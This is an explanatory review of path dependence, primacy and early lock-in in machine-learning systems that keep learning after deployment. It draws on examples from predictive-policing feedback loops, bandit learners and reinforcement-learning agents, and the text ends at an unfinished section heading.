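# Path dependence and early lock-in in deployed models that keep learning from use

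## How a deployed system keeps learning, and what early lock-in means

A machine-learning model is deployed when it starts answering questions or making decisions for real users. Most models stop learning at that point, but some continue, either because their developers retrain them on users' reactions or because the software around them saves notes and records for use in later tasks. Two identical copies of such a system can come to behave differently because they served different users, or the same users in a different order. This raises the question of whether early experience shapes the system more than later experience does, and if so, whether later experience or an engineer can undo its effects.

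### Three places to keep what a system learns

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. When an operator retrains a spam filter every night on the messages users marked as junk, the filter stores what it learns in its weights. One person's click very slightly changes the filter for everyone, and an engineer who later inspects the weights cannot easily tell which click caused which change.

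A memory bank is a store of text records outside the model's weights that the system writes during use and reads in later tasks. For example, a personal assistant might note "vegetarian, dislikes long emails" and consult the note a week later. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes how this works for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks step by step. The agent works through a stream of tasks and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each, where 1 means a pass. A separate module then updates the memory based on what the agent did and, in some versions, on the reward. From then on, each action depends on the memory as well as on what the agent has seen and done in the current task.

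A retrieval store holds the records of past cases themselves, and a search picks out a few of them for each new case. For example, a help desk might have ten thousand closed tickets. The software finds the three most similar to a new complaint and shows them to a language model, which drafts a reply. Once the staff send that reply and close the new ticket, it joins the store, and a later search may find it. The boundary between a retrieval store and a memory bank is blurry. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrieval that only read from a collection has grown into memory that systems both read and write, and that lasts from one session to the next.

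Either kind of store changes the context, the text that the model reads before it answers, but leaves the weights unchanged. Hou and colleagues observe that older research on continual learning mostly assumed that learning happens before deployment and that the weights hold the result. Current definitions are broader, and the one in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers updates to the weights, to lasting state outside the model, or to both.

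Early influence is easier to undo in a memory bank than in a model's weights. An engineer can find a bad note in the memory bank and delete it, but correcting weights usually means going back to a checkpoint, a saved earlier version, and losing whatever the model has learned since. However, developers can also copy mistakes from one model to another when they share stored experience. The agents in *Learning on the Job* (2026) have frozen weights and learn through stores of experience that developers can give to a different model. A mistake from one system's first week could therefore affect a system that didn't have the original experience.

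### Why developers want learning after release

The fullest recent case comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. They use the term "train-then-fix" for the usual practice of training a system at length, freezing it, and releasing it. This worked well for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed policy, because the rules of Go do not change during a match. Most settings in which systems are deployed do change, and Behdin and colleagues list four kinds of change after release. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommender shifts its users' tastes. The surroundings also change by themselves, with the seasons or as hardware ages. The people in charge revise their goals. Finally, the system meets situations that its finite training did not cover.

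Under these conditions, a frozen system's performance declines until somebody notices and retrains it, then recovers and starts to decline again. If the system still receives a usable score for its results, such as clicks or completed rides, Behdin and colleagues see little excuse for ignoring that score. Their commercial examples include Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that its maker updates within hours, and the ride company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced an algorithm that kept learning from the outcome of each match between driver and rider. Every match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's team credited the algorithm with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

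Factories have a more practical reason to keep updating a deployed model. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses Bosch maintenance data spanning 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data for the company to keep all of it and retrain from scratch each time a configuration enters production. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

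These cases are all successes, so the position paper that presents them can't be used to estimate how often such systems go wrong. There is also a good reason most released models stay frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning in deployment. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an outside sign-off. These all apply to one particular set of weights, so when the weights change, they describe a model that is no longer running.

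Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a system isn't safe either, since a frozen system decays or needs people to step in. They recommend constant monitoring, with a fallback policy ready. This is a fair answer to the worry about out-of-date certificates, but it does less to address the worry about early lock-in. The first item on their own list, a system whose actions alter what it meets next, is a feedback loop. The system's outputs help determine the data it learns from, which can make small accidents last.

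### Keyboards and increasing returns

Economists studied path dependence in technologies well before anyone worried about it in deployed models. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on its outcome. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs were multiplying. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Typists then learned the layout that offices owned, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, because refitting machines had become cheap while retraining typists was still expensive. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled such contests under increasing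 returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical example. Some buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, other buyers the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the buyers who preferred B choose A, and the lead can only grow, so the winner depends on which buyers happened to come to the market first. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that the winner need not be the efficient choice and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge it. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example, citing studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at 2 to 6 percent at most, though Puffert points out that they never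 addressed David's account of how QWERTY won.

### Order effects, primacy, recency and lock-in

A learning system is path dependent if its final state depends on the order or accidents of what it encountered, as well as on the total content. A process can depend on accidents without depending on order. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, Page (2005) distinguishes processes in which the sequence of past events matters from those in which only the collection of events matters. He places the Pólya urn, the textbook model of early luck that lasts, in the second group.

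A made-up example helps distinguish four narrower claims. Suppose an assistant learns whether to write short or long answers from twenty user reactions, and ten favour each.

An order effect is a measured difference in outcome when the same items come in a different order. If the assistant ends up writing short answers when the "short" reactions came first, and long answers when the "long" ones did, it shows an order effect and also primacy, meaning that early inputs have more influence than later inputs of the same kind. If it follows whichever ten came last, it shows an order effect and recency, meaning that later inputs have more influence. An order effect can also occur without primacy or recency. For example, the assistant might learn to match length to the question when the two kinds of reaction alternate, but learn nothing useful when they come in two blocks.

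Lock-in is a stronger claim than primacy because it requires an early influence to persist despite a fair amount of later contrary evidence. Suppose an assistant leans towards short answers after the twenty evenly split reactions. If it switches after five more reactions in favour of long answers, it shows primacy without lock-in, but if it still writes short answers after fifty more, it is locked in. "A fair amount" is a judgement, so anyone who claims lock-in should state the amount.

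The persistence of an early habit doesn't show that it is locked in. An assistant that never writes long answers gets no reactions to them, so it has no evidence against its habit of writing short ones. It might drop that habit after trying a few long answers.

Page stresses that history can affect what happens at every moment without affecting the long-run pattern. By a standard theorem, a process settles into the same long-run pattern whatever happened at the start if it has a finite number of states, fixed rules of change and some route from every state to every other. An early influence can last for ever only if one of those conditions fails. But the theorem doesn't specify how long the process takes to settle, and an early influence that would fade over ten years may well outlast the product.

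### A simple learner forgets its beginnings

It is tempting to assume that first impressions count most in anything that learns. A small calculation points the other way. Many learning rules have this form:

new estimate = old estimate + step × (new input − old estimate)

Each update gives the newest input a weight equal to the step, and multiplies the weight of everything earlier by one minus the step.

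For a running average, the step at the nth input is 1/n. The first input starts with a weight of 1, which later updates multiply by 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, up to 49/50 at the 50th update. Its weight is then 1/50, or 0.02, the same as every other input's.

A designer might instead fix the step at 0.1 so that the system can keep up with a changing world. The first of 50 inputs then enters with a weight of 0.1, and each of the 49 later updates shrinks that weight by a tenth, which leaves 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.0006. The last input has a weight of 0.1, about 175 times as much, and the latest seven inputs together outweigh everything before them. The designer's starting value keeps a weight of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

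This formula produces primacy only if the steps shrink faster than those of a running average. With a step of 1/n², the first input still holds just over half of the total weight after 50 updates.

| Step at the nth input | Weight of the 1st input after 50 updates | Weight of the 50th input |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n (running average) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.0006 | 0.1 |
| 1/n² | 0.51 | 0.0004 |

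Large neural networks are far more complicated than this, but people who train them in stages mainly worry about an effect in the same direction as the middle row. Hou and colleagues name catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages performance on older ones, as the central obstacle in classical continual learning. Primacy in a deployed system therefore needs some further cause, and there are four good candidates. A system that helps choose its own data may never collect the evidence that would correct an early mistake. A network can lose plasticity, becoming less able to learn new things after long or narrow training. An agent that retrieves its own past answers may copy an early error into new records, which later searches then find. A fact near the beginning of a language model's context may affect the answer more than the same fact further down.

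Loss of plasticity resembles the bottom row of the table, since later inputs move the system less and less. Self-chosen data and copied records can instead change the inputs without changing the update rule. A learner with a fixed step of 0.1 in theory forgets its early inputs, but it may stay close to where it began because it keeps receiving the same sort of input.

### Tests that tell the claims apart

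Giving the system the same items in a different order tests whether order matters. The test works best alongside a version without memory, which shows how much of the difference comes from the items themselves. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), on a method that speeds up agents by predicting their next steps, includes such a comparison over three orders and six benchmarks. Without memory, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on five benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the sixth. With full memory, accuracy on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, ranged from 38.0% when similar tasks were grouped together to 42.4% when they were shuffled. The proposed explanation for this order effect is that grouping makes the early memories less varied, but grouped and shuffled orders differ throughout the run, so the cause could also lie later. Shuffling only the first half of the tasks in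 some runs and only the second half in others would help separate these possibilities.

Measuring the effect of task order also requires repeating identical runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same items in the same order can diverge. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) separates the two sources of variation on ALFWorld, attributing 1.8 to task order and 1.1 to the model's random sampling. If these are independent standard deviations, order accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance between runs. Random sampling accounts for the rest, which is enough to make a single pair of runs misleading.

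Neither experiment measures lock-in. To measure it, an experimenter lets the system learn that one answer is right, then supplies evidence for the opposite answer and counts how much the system needs before its behaviour changes. Repeating the run with the two answers swapped helps avoid mistaking an initial bias for lock-in. Behdin and colleagues advise developers to do something similar before release, by deliberately disturbing the rewards or skewing the observations. They intend this as a stress test of adaptability, but it also tests for lock-in when the disturbance contradicts what the system learned first.

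If a system doesn't change what it learned early in response to later evidence, its history may be the cause, or the new material may just be hard to learn. To find out which, one can give only the later evidence to a fresh copy of the system, with an empty memory or the original weights. The early experience is the obstacle if the fresh copy learns and the experienced one doesn't, but probably not if both fail.

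Developers also need to know whether updates have improved the system they released, and the answer can depend on which earlier version they compare it with. The benchmark *ContinualDrive* (2026) updates a deployed planner for self-driving cars on one group of traffic scenarios at a time, in three task orders, and compares the result with the planner as first deployed. Across twelve runs of one planner, driving performance in simulation had dropped by the end of the updates. Backward transfer, a common measure of forgetting that compares a system with its state just after it learned each task, showed no detectable change.

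## Predictive policing: a system that chooses its own data

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to place patrols. Officers on patrol find crimes, which are added to the records used for the next forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents an exactly solvable model of this loop. The model shows how early records can matter more than later ones even when the system counts every record equally.

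### One officer and two districts

Ensign and colleagues model a precinct with one police officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer picks a district at random, with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. If A has 60 recorded crimes and B has 40, the officer goes to A with probability 0.6. Each crime the officer finds there adds one to A's count, while B's count stays the same that day, however much crime took place in B. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate, which favors the system. The goal is to police each district in proportion to its share of crime.

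This process is a version of the Pólya urn. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. In the standard version, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the policing version, the extra ball is added only if the officer finds a crime. When both districts have the same crime rate, the only difference from the standard urn is that on some days no ball is added.

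The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, so the first draw is equally likely to be either colour. If it adds a red ball, the urn is 2:1 and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. A second red makes it 3:1, and the probability rises to 3/4. The share of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, but it has no tendency to move towards one half. Ensign and colleagues cite a theorem that the long-run share follows a Beta(n_r, n_b) distribution, where n_r and n_b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. For a 1:1 start this distribution is flat, so a final share near 5% is as likely as one near 50%. Two districts with identical crime can therefore end up with almost any division of police between them, and the records will seem to justify it.

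Suppose that eight of the first ten added balls are red. The probability of this from a 1:1 start is 1/11, the same as for an even split. The urn now has nine red balls and three black, and it behaves as if it had started that way, so the expected final share of red is 9/12, or 0.75. The chance that black ends up in the majority is about 3%.

Early balls influence the urn's final mix more than later ones. Changing the first added ball from black to red raises the expected final share of red from 1/3 to 2/3, while changing the hundredth raises it by about 0.01. Yet any sequence of eight reds and two blacks leads to the same 9:3 urn. The first ball has more influence only because it affects which balls come next.

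It is less clear that the urn shows lock-in. Six black balls from an outside source would bring the 9:3 urn back to even. The officer could collect the same evidence in B but rarely goes there. The longer this continues, the more evidence it takes to correct the imbalance. At 900:300, it takes 600 black balls.

### How much neutral data is enough

A developer who wants a fair start might give both districts the same number of records. In the urn model, the total number of records also matters.

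| Starting balls | Standard deviation of the final share | Urn after eight reds in ten added balls | Expected final share from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.29 | 9:3 | 0.75 |
| 10:10 | 0.11 | 18:12 | 0.60 |
| 100:100 | 0.035 | 108:102 | 0.51 |

With 100 balls of each colour, the same run of luck barely changes the outcome. A large stock of records likewise protects the system from chance events after launch, but it also preserves any bias that was there before. If years of lopsided patrols have left 150 records in A and 50 in B, and crime in the two is equal, A's final share will stay near 0.75, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

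### When one district has slightly more crime

Equal crime rates are a special case. Ensign and colleagues show that if visits find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the system settles wholly on B with probability 1, whatever the starting mix, as long as it includes both colours.

To see why, take an urn that already has the correct shares, 47.6% for A and 52.4% for B. The chance that the next added ball belongs to A is

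0.476 × 0.10 / (0.476 × 0.10 + 0.524 × 0.11) ≈ 0.452

This is less than A's current share, so A's share falls on average, as it does at every other mix of the two colours. B benefits in two ways, because it has more records and so gets more visits, and because each visit to B finds slightly more crime than a visit to A.

This is runaway feedback, but it isn't path dependence in the limit, because every start leads to the same end. That limit is very far off, however. If the urn follows its average course, the ratio of A's records to B's halves only when B's records have grown 2,048-fold (2 to the power 11). From a 100:100 start, that would take one officer nearly 8,000 years of daily visits, and A would still receive a third of the visits. If early luck had made the urn 9:3 in favour of A, each district would have 531,441 records before B caught up. So over any period that matters to a police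 department, the starting balls and first draws largely decide the outcome. Larger differences take over much sooner. At 10% against 50%, the ratio halves each time B's records grow about 2.4-fold.

Whether the end state is a failure depends on the goal. An officer who only wants to find as many crimes as possible should go to B every day. But if the goal is to police each district in proportion to its crime, the result is badly wrong, because a district with nearly half of the crime gets no police.

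### Residents' reports and a correction to the inputs

Police also learn of crimes from residents' reports, which can come from a district that no officer visited. When Ensign and colleagues add such reports at the true crime rate, the urn settles on the same share from any starting point. With equal crime rates that share is one half, so early luck no longer decides the long-run result. An early imbalance can still last a long time. Halving it takes about 45 times as many records as the urn already holds if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the records, and about three times as many if they carry half.

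When crime rates differ, some distortion remains. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula gives A 46.4% of the visits if reports and discoveries are weighted equally, when the correct figure is 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues rightly emphasise that reports can't entirely remove the runaway effect, but in this example, adding reports means that A's share is off by about one percentage point, instead of one area receiving every visit.

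The proposed remedy is to discard some discovered crimes before they reach the software. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the department drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then contribute equally to the records (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new one only if the two colours differ. The shares then converge to the true crime rates. The method needs no access to the software's internal workings, but at a 90:10 split it keeps only 18% of discoveries. It also relies on officers finding crime at its true rate in both places.

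### The Oakland simulations

The company PredPol, founded in 2012, sold one of the best-known predictive policing systems. Its published algorithm borrows from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. In the algorithm, each place has a constant background rate of crime, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there by an amount that fades exponentially. Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied this algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, while health surveys suggested drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. If police had used the algorithm every day in 2011, it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

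That result comes from biased records, without feedback. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to its data. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then kept rising further above the rate elsewhere. They assumed the 20% increase, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in Oakland.

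Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. They compared the Oakland district with the most recorded drug crimes, which began with 609 balls, with the second-highest, which began with 379, and then with a randomly chosen district that began with only 7. Based on survey-based estimates of drug use, the top district should have received 56.7% of the police in the first comparison and 61.0% in the second. When only discovered crimes counted, both simulations converged on sending all of the police there. When reports were weighted equally, the top district's share settled closer to the right value but was still too high, at about 60% and 66% according to the formula. With the correction, the simulations approached the right values.

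These urns also had a limited memory, because each ball disappeared with a probability of 1% per round. Forgetting erases the effect of a bad start for the simple learner with a fixed step, but here it can make that effect permanent. Once the last ball of one colour disappears, an officer guided only by discovered crimes never visits that district again. Even with equal crime rates, the officer would eventually visit only one district, determined by chance.

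The results were messier for PredPol's own algorithm. Ensign and colleagues ran it 300 times for a simulated year, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days. Its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not converge on the correct share. After the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the correct share.

### Objections and evidence from real cities

PredPol replied that it used neither drug offences nor arrests in its predictions. Lum answered in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests, and that even representative records become unrepresentative once the algorithm determines where police look. That happens only if police discoveries enter the records, so a system that learns purely from residents' calls would avoid this particular loop.

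A model that learns only from victims' reports could still be wrong. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, trained such a model on simulated crime in Bogotá, where the share of victims who go to the police varies by district. The model predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots in a district where 13% of victims reported crimes, and 126.1% in one where 28% did. Patrols did not affect the data, so this error would persist without any feedback.

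The urn model has only one officer and two districts. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated a more realistic city, with 40 or 400 officers spread across Baltimore's neighbourhoods for 300 simulated days, using real crime records. It compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes cluster. Inequality between neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, in six under a map of the past month's crimes, and in three under a map that kept at least a year of them. The map with the longer record also changed most slowly in most settings. This is what the urn model would lead us to expect, because each new record is a smaller share of a larger total.

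However, the drift was less regular in Baltimore than in the urn. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods sometimes narrowed for a while before it could widen in the other direction. When all crime types were included, patrols mostly drifted towards white neighbourhoods, but PredPol drifted towards Black ones when it used only aggravated assaults. Despite its faster drift, PredPol was also the most accurate and the most even-handed system on average in most settings. Semsar and colleagues did not model any effect of patrols on crime, which is an important omission.

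The best field evidence on that effect comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study of a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. The software divided the area into boxes 500 feet on a side and flagged the 24 riskiest in each police district for every shift. In November 2019 the department changed the crime types behind the forecasts, but PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones that they didn't. Flagging boxes cut serious property and violent crime in them by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or nearly 30%. It also added more than 0.5 calls about gunshots per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.486.

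The forecast used both serious crimes and gunshot calls as inputs, so the feedback ran in two directions. When a patrol deters a burglary, the box gets fewer records and a lower score next time, the opposite of what happens in the urn model. When a patrol leads to more gunshot calls, the score rises. The flagged boxes in this deployment also changed often. Of those flagged at least once in about nine months of day shifts, 83% were flagged on thirty shifts or fewer. This makes it unlikely that a few boxes took over completely, although the flagged boxes could still have clustered in the same neighbourhoods.

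*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), co-written by two of PredPol's founders, reports an earlier field test. Each day, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received patrol maps from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the mapped boxes on the algorithm's days, but arrests per crime were no higher, and the ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly. The trial is useful for comparing the software with analysts but is a poor test for feedback, because both kinds of day occurred in the same divisions and any distortion in the shared records would have affected both.

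PredPol's history is unlikely to settle the question. The Markup (2021) found few independent reviews of such programs, and the programs' data were not public. PredPol later became Geolitica, and The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reported that it would shut down at the end of that year. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers. According to the digital-rights group EFF, SoundThinking had bought the rival system HunchLab in 2018.

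### Learners that never explore

The officer in the urn model occasionally visits the district with less recorded crime. PredPol's rule is stricter. It flags only the highest-scoring boxes, much like a greedy algorithm in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees the reward only of the one it picks. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best so far and never tries another just to find out more.

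*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a greedy learner tries two actions once each and then, with probability 1/4, sticks with the worse one forever. This would happen, for instance, if the worse action always gave a reward of 0.5, while the better one gave 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. If the better action gives 0 on its only trial, the learner never tries it again and so never corrects its low estimate. In an exercise from the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the learner first tries each action a fixed number of times, but the chance that it then abandons the better one forever is still at least proportional to the gap between their average rewards.

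*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies exactly when this can happen in problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. It depends on whether there is a decoy, a false picture of the world in which a worse option is the best one and has the same average reward as in reality. A learner that holds this picture keeps choosing the worse option, and the rewards it sees are consistent with the picture. If a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one sample of each option has some chance of getting stuck permanently, though the chance may be very small. If no decoy exists, the learner eventually learns to choose the best option, whatever data it starts with. For example, if the average rewards of two options are known to add up to a fixed total, learning about one also reveals the other, so no decoy is possible.

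Users may not supply the missing exploration themselves. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make several choices in a row, see everyone's earlier results, and experiment only when it benefits them. People who share their experiences of using an AI tool are one intended example. For any fixed number of choices per person, the group has some chance of settling on the worse option for good. This can happen because each person sees the same discouraging results for the better option and has too few choices to make testing it again worthwhile. Banihashem and colleagues conclude that someone outside the group must drive the exploration.

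*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reviews the usual remedies: trying every option in turn at the start, choosing at random some of the time, or favouring options the learner knows little about. It also finds that a greedy learner can do well when it has very many options, because it keeps moving on to new ones after disappointing results.

Most simply, the police precinct could choose the district by a fair coin toss on one day in ten and estimate crime rates only from those days. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, a thousand such visits to each district would typically put each district's estimated share of crime within about three percentage points of the truth. One officer would need 55 years to make these visits, but a force of a hundred could make them in under seven months. The burden would fall on the people who live where the random patrols go. Slivkins and colleagues raise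 the same objection to exploration in general, that it burdens the current user mostly for the benefit of later ones.

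## Reinforcement learning agents that overfit their first experience

Heavy training on its earliest experience can cause a reinforcement learning agent to fail to learn from evidence it collects later, even when it trains on that evidence repeatedly. This differs from greedy learning, where the learner can stay with a bad option because it never collects the evidence against it.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which actions to choose or how much reward each one will bring. New experience is often slow or expensive to collect, so many agents store past observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. The replay ratio is the number of training updates an agent makes per step of new experience.

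### Why old experience gets more training

If a buffer keeps everything, the earliest experience stays in it longest and at first has little competition. Suppose an agent takes a million steps and, after each one, trains on 100 experiences drawn at random from the buffer. On average it draws the experience from step i this many times:

100 × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/1,000,000)

This comes to about 1,439 draws for the first experience, 691 for the thousandth, 69 for the one halfway through and 11 for the one at step 900,000. A higher replay ratio multiplies all of these numbers.

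Extra training on early experience doesn't by itself prove that an agent favors that experience, because by the end of the run the agent draws old and new experience equally often. A network shaped only by its recent batches would give the two equal weight. The extra training matters only if it leaves the network in a state that later training can't repair.

### A hundred observations against a million

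Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of overfitting to early experience on a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling movement, which normally makes one update per step. In a second version, the agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to one update per step. It still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

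The damage looks like lock-in because later experiences outnumbered early ones by nearly 10,000 to 1, and later updates did so by nearly 10 to 1. However, the damaged agent collected the later experience itself, and a robot that can't run might not collect anything worth learning from.

Nikishin and colleagues addressed this objection with another experiment. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, enough to make it perform badly on the same task, then gave its buffer to a new agent with fresh weights and the same settings. Over ten runs, the new agent's scores rose quickly towards the best possible. The records were therefore good enough to learn from, and the obstacle was the first agent's weights. The new agent also received the early records, so the harm probably came from training on them so much before others arrived, not from anything misleading in them.

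The same problem appeared in a task where an agent must swing up a pole and balance it, and is rewarded only for success. About 2% of the attempts in one agent's buffer had reached the goal, but the agent learned nothing from them. Since it already had successful attempts to learn from, more exploration was not the obvious cure that it was for the police officer who rarely visits one district.

### Resets that keep the buffer

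As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting the last few layers of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They tested this with three algorithms. SPR played the 26 video games of Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only 100,000 steps per game. SAC and DrQ controlled simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC from direct measurements such as joint positions and DrQ from camera images.

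| Algorithm | Part reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All layers | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, from 20 runs per game or 10 per control task. On the Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The maximum for a control task is 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals for SAC overlap, so its gain is less certain than the other two.

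Resets helped most when agents reused their data heavily. They improved SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and more than doubled SAC's score at 32 updates per step. They made little difference when the task was to make a cheetah run, which SAC already learned reliably. SPR gained nothing from resets when its reward estimates covered the next three steps, but gained up to 40% when they covered the next 20, which makes the estimates noisier.

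A reset keeps the agent's experience but removes the effect of the order in which it arrived. The new layers train from the start on a broad sample of the buffer, whereas the original layers began with only a handful of observations. Agents usually recovered within a few thousand steps, and then often did better than before. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance. DrQ's results show that the imbalance in the buffer can't be the whole cause. Its buffer held only the latest 100,000 experiences, so the earliest ones eventually dropped out, but resets still raised its score by a third.

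The main drawback of resets is that performance briefly collapses after each one. This hardly matters in a simulation, but it can be serious where mistakes cause harm. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) found that resetting an agent led to significantly more failures during training. Agents in such settings may also need help with their early experience, because penalties for early accidents can discourage them from exploring.

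Resets may also leave some of the overfitting in place. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a SAC agent still overfitted its early data after seven resets, because old experience continued to dominate its training. More frequent resets can make this worse if they come with a higher replay ratio. The paper instead proposes sampling old experience less often. Gentler ways of forgetting can also work. In *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) selectively altered weights based on how strongly the network's output depends on them, and outperformed their baselines on control tasks. Adding simple random noise to the weights also helped.

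### Warm starts and critical periods

Early training can also do lasting damage to networks that don't choose their own data. When new data arrive, it is faster to continue from a network's existing weights, called a warm start, than to train again from random weights. By 2020 researchers had found that warm-started networks often do worse on unseen examples than networks trained from scratch, even when both have trained on the same data by the end. Some training settings close the gap, but they tend to cancel the time savings. A remedy called Shrink and Perturb makes all the weights smaller and adds a little noise to them before training resumes.

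Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, had found a larger effect. They trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, blurring them at first to imitate a childhood cataract. The network then trained on clear photographs for 160 epochs, or passes through the training set. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rate was up to three times that of a network trained only on clear photographs.

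Achille and colleagues limited the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it began. It did the most harm at around epoch 30 and little or none later. This is good evidence of primacy, because the same blurred images had more effect early than late. The harm also counts as lock-in if 160 epochs of clear images are a fair amount of contrary evidence.

Networks did recover fully from early training on upside-down images or scrambled labels. Pure noise did less lasting damage than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that blurred images teach the network, falsely, that photographs have no fine detail.

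### Loss of plasticity

In a critical period, the content of the early data causes the damage. Long training alone can also make a network lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, *Nature*, 2024) trained a network on thousands of equally difficult tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

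In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs. The decline was worse for a simulated ant, whose walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

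The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a very small part of the network throughout training. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer, and occasionally gives one of the least useful units new random input weights. It sets the unit's output weights to zero so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does, and protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the last layer of the 100-class network, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. A penalty on large weights also helped in many cases. The popular training methods Adam, dropout and normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse.

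A network that loses plasticity, and so learns less and less, does not necessarily favour what it learned first. Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between when a class arrived and how accurately the network recognised it. The network kept training on the old classes alongside the new, and loss of plasticity reduced its overall accuracy. A deployed system could therefore become worse at learning without being biased towards its first users.

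### Do large language models lose plasticity?

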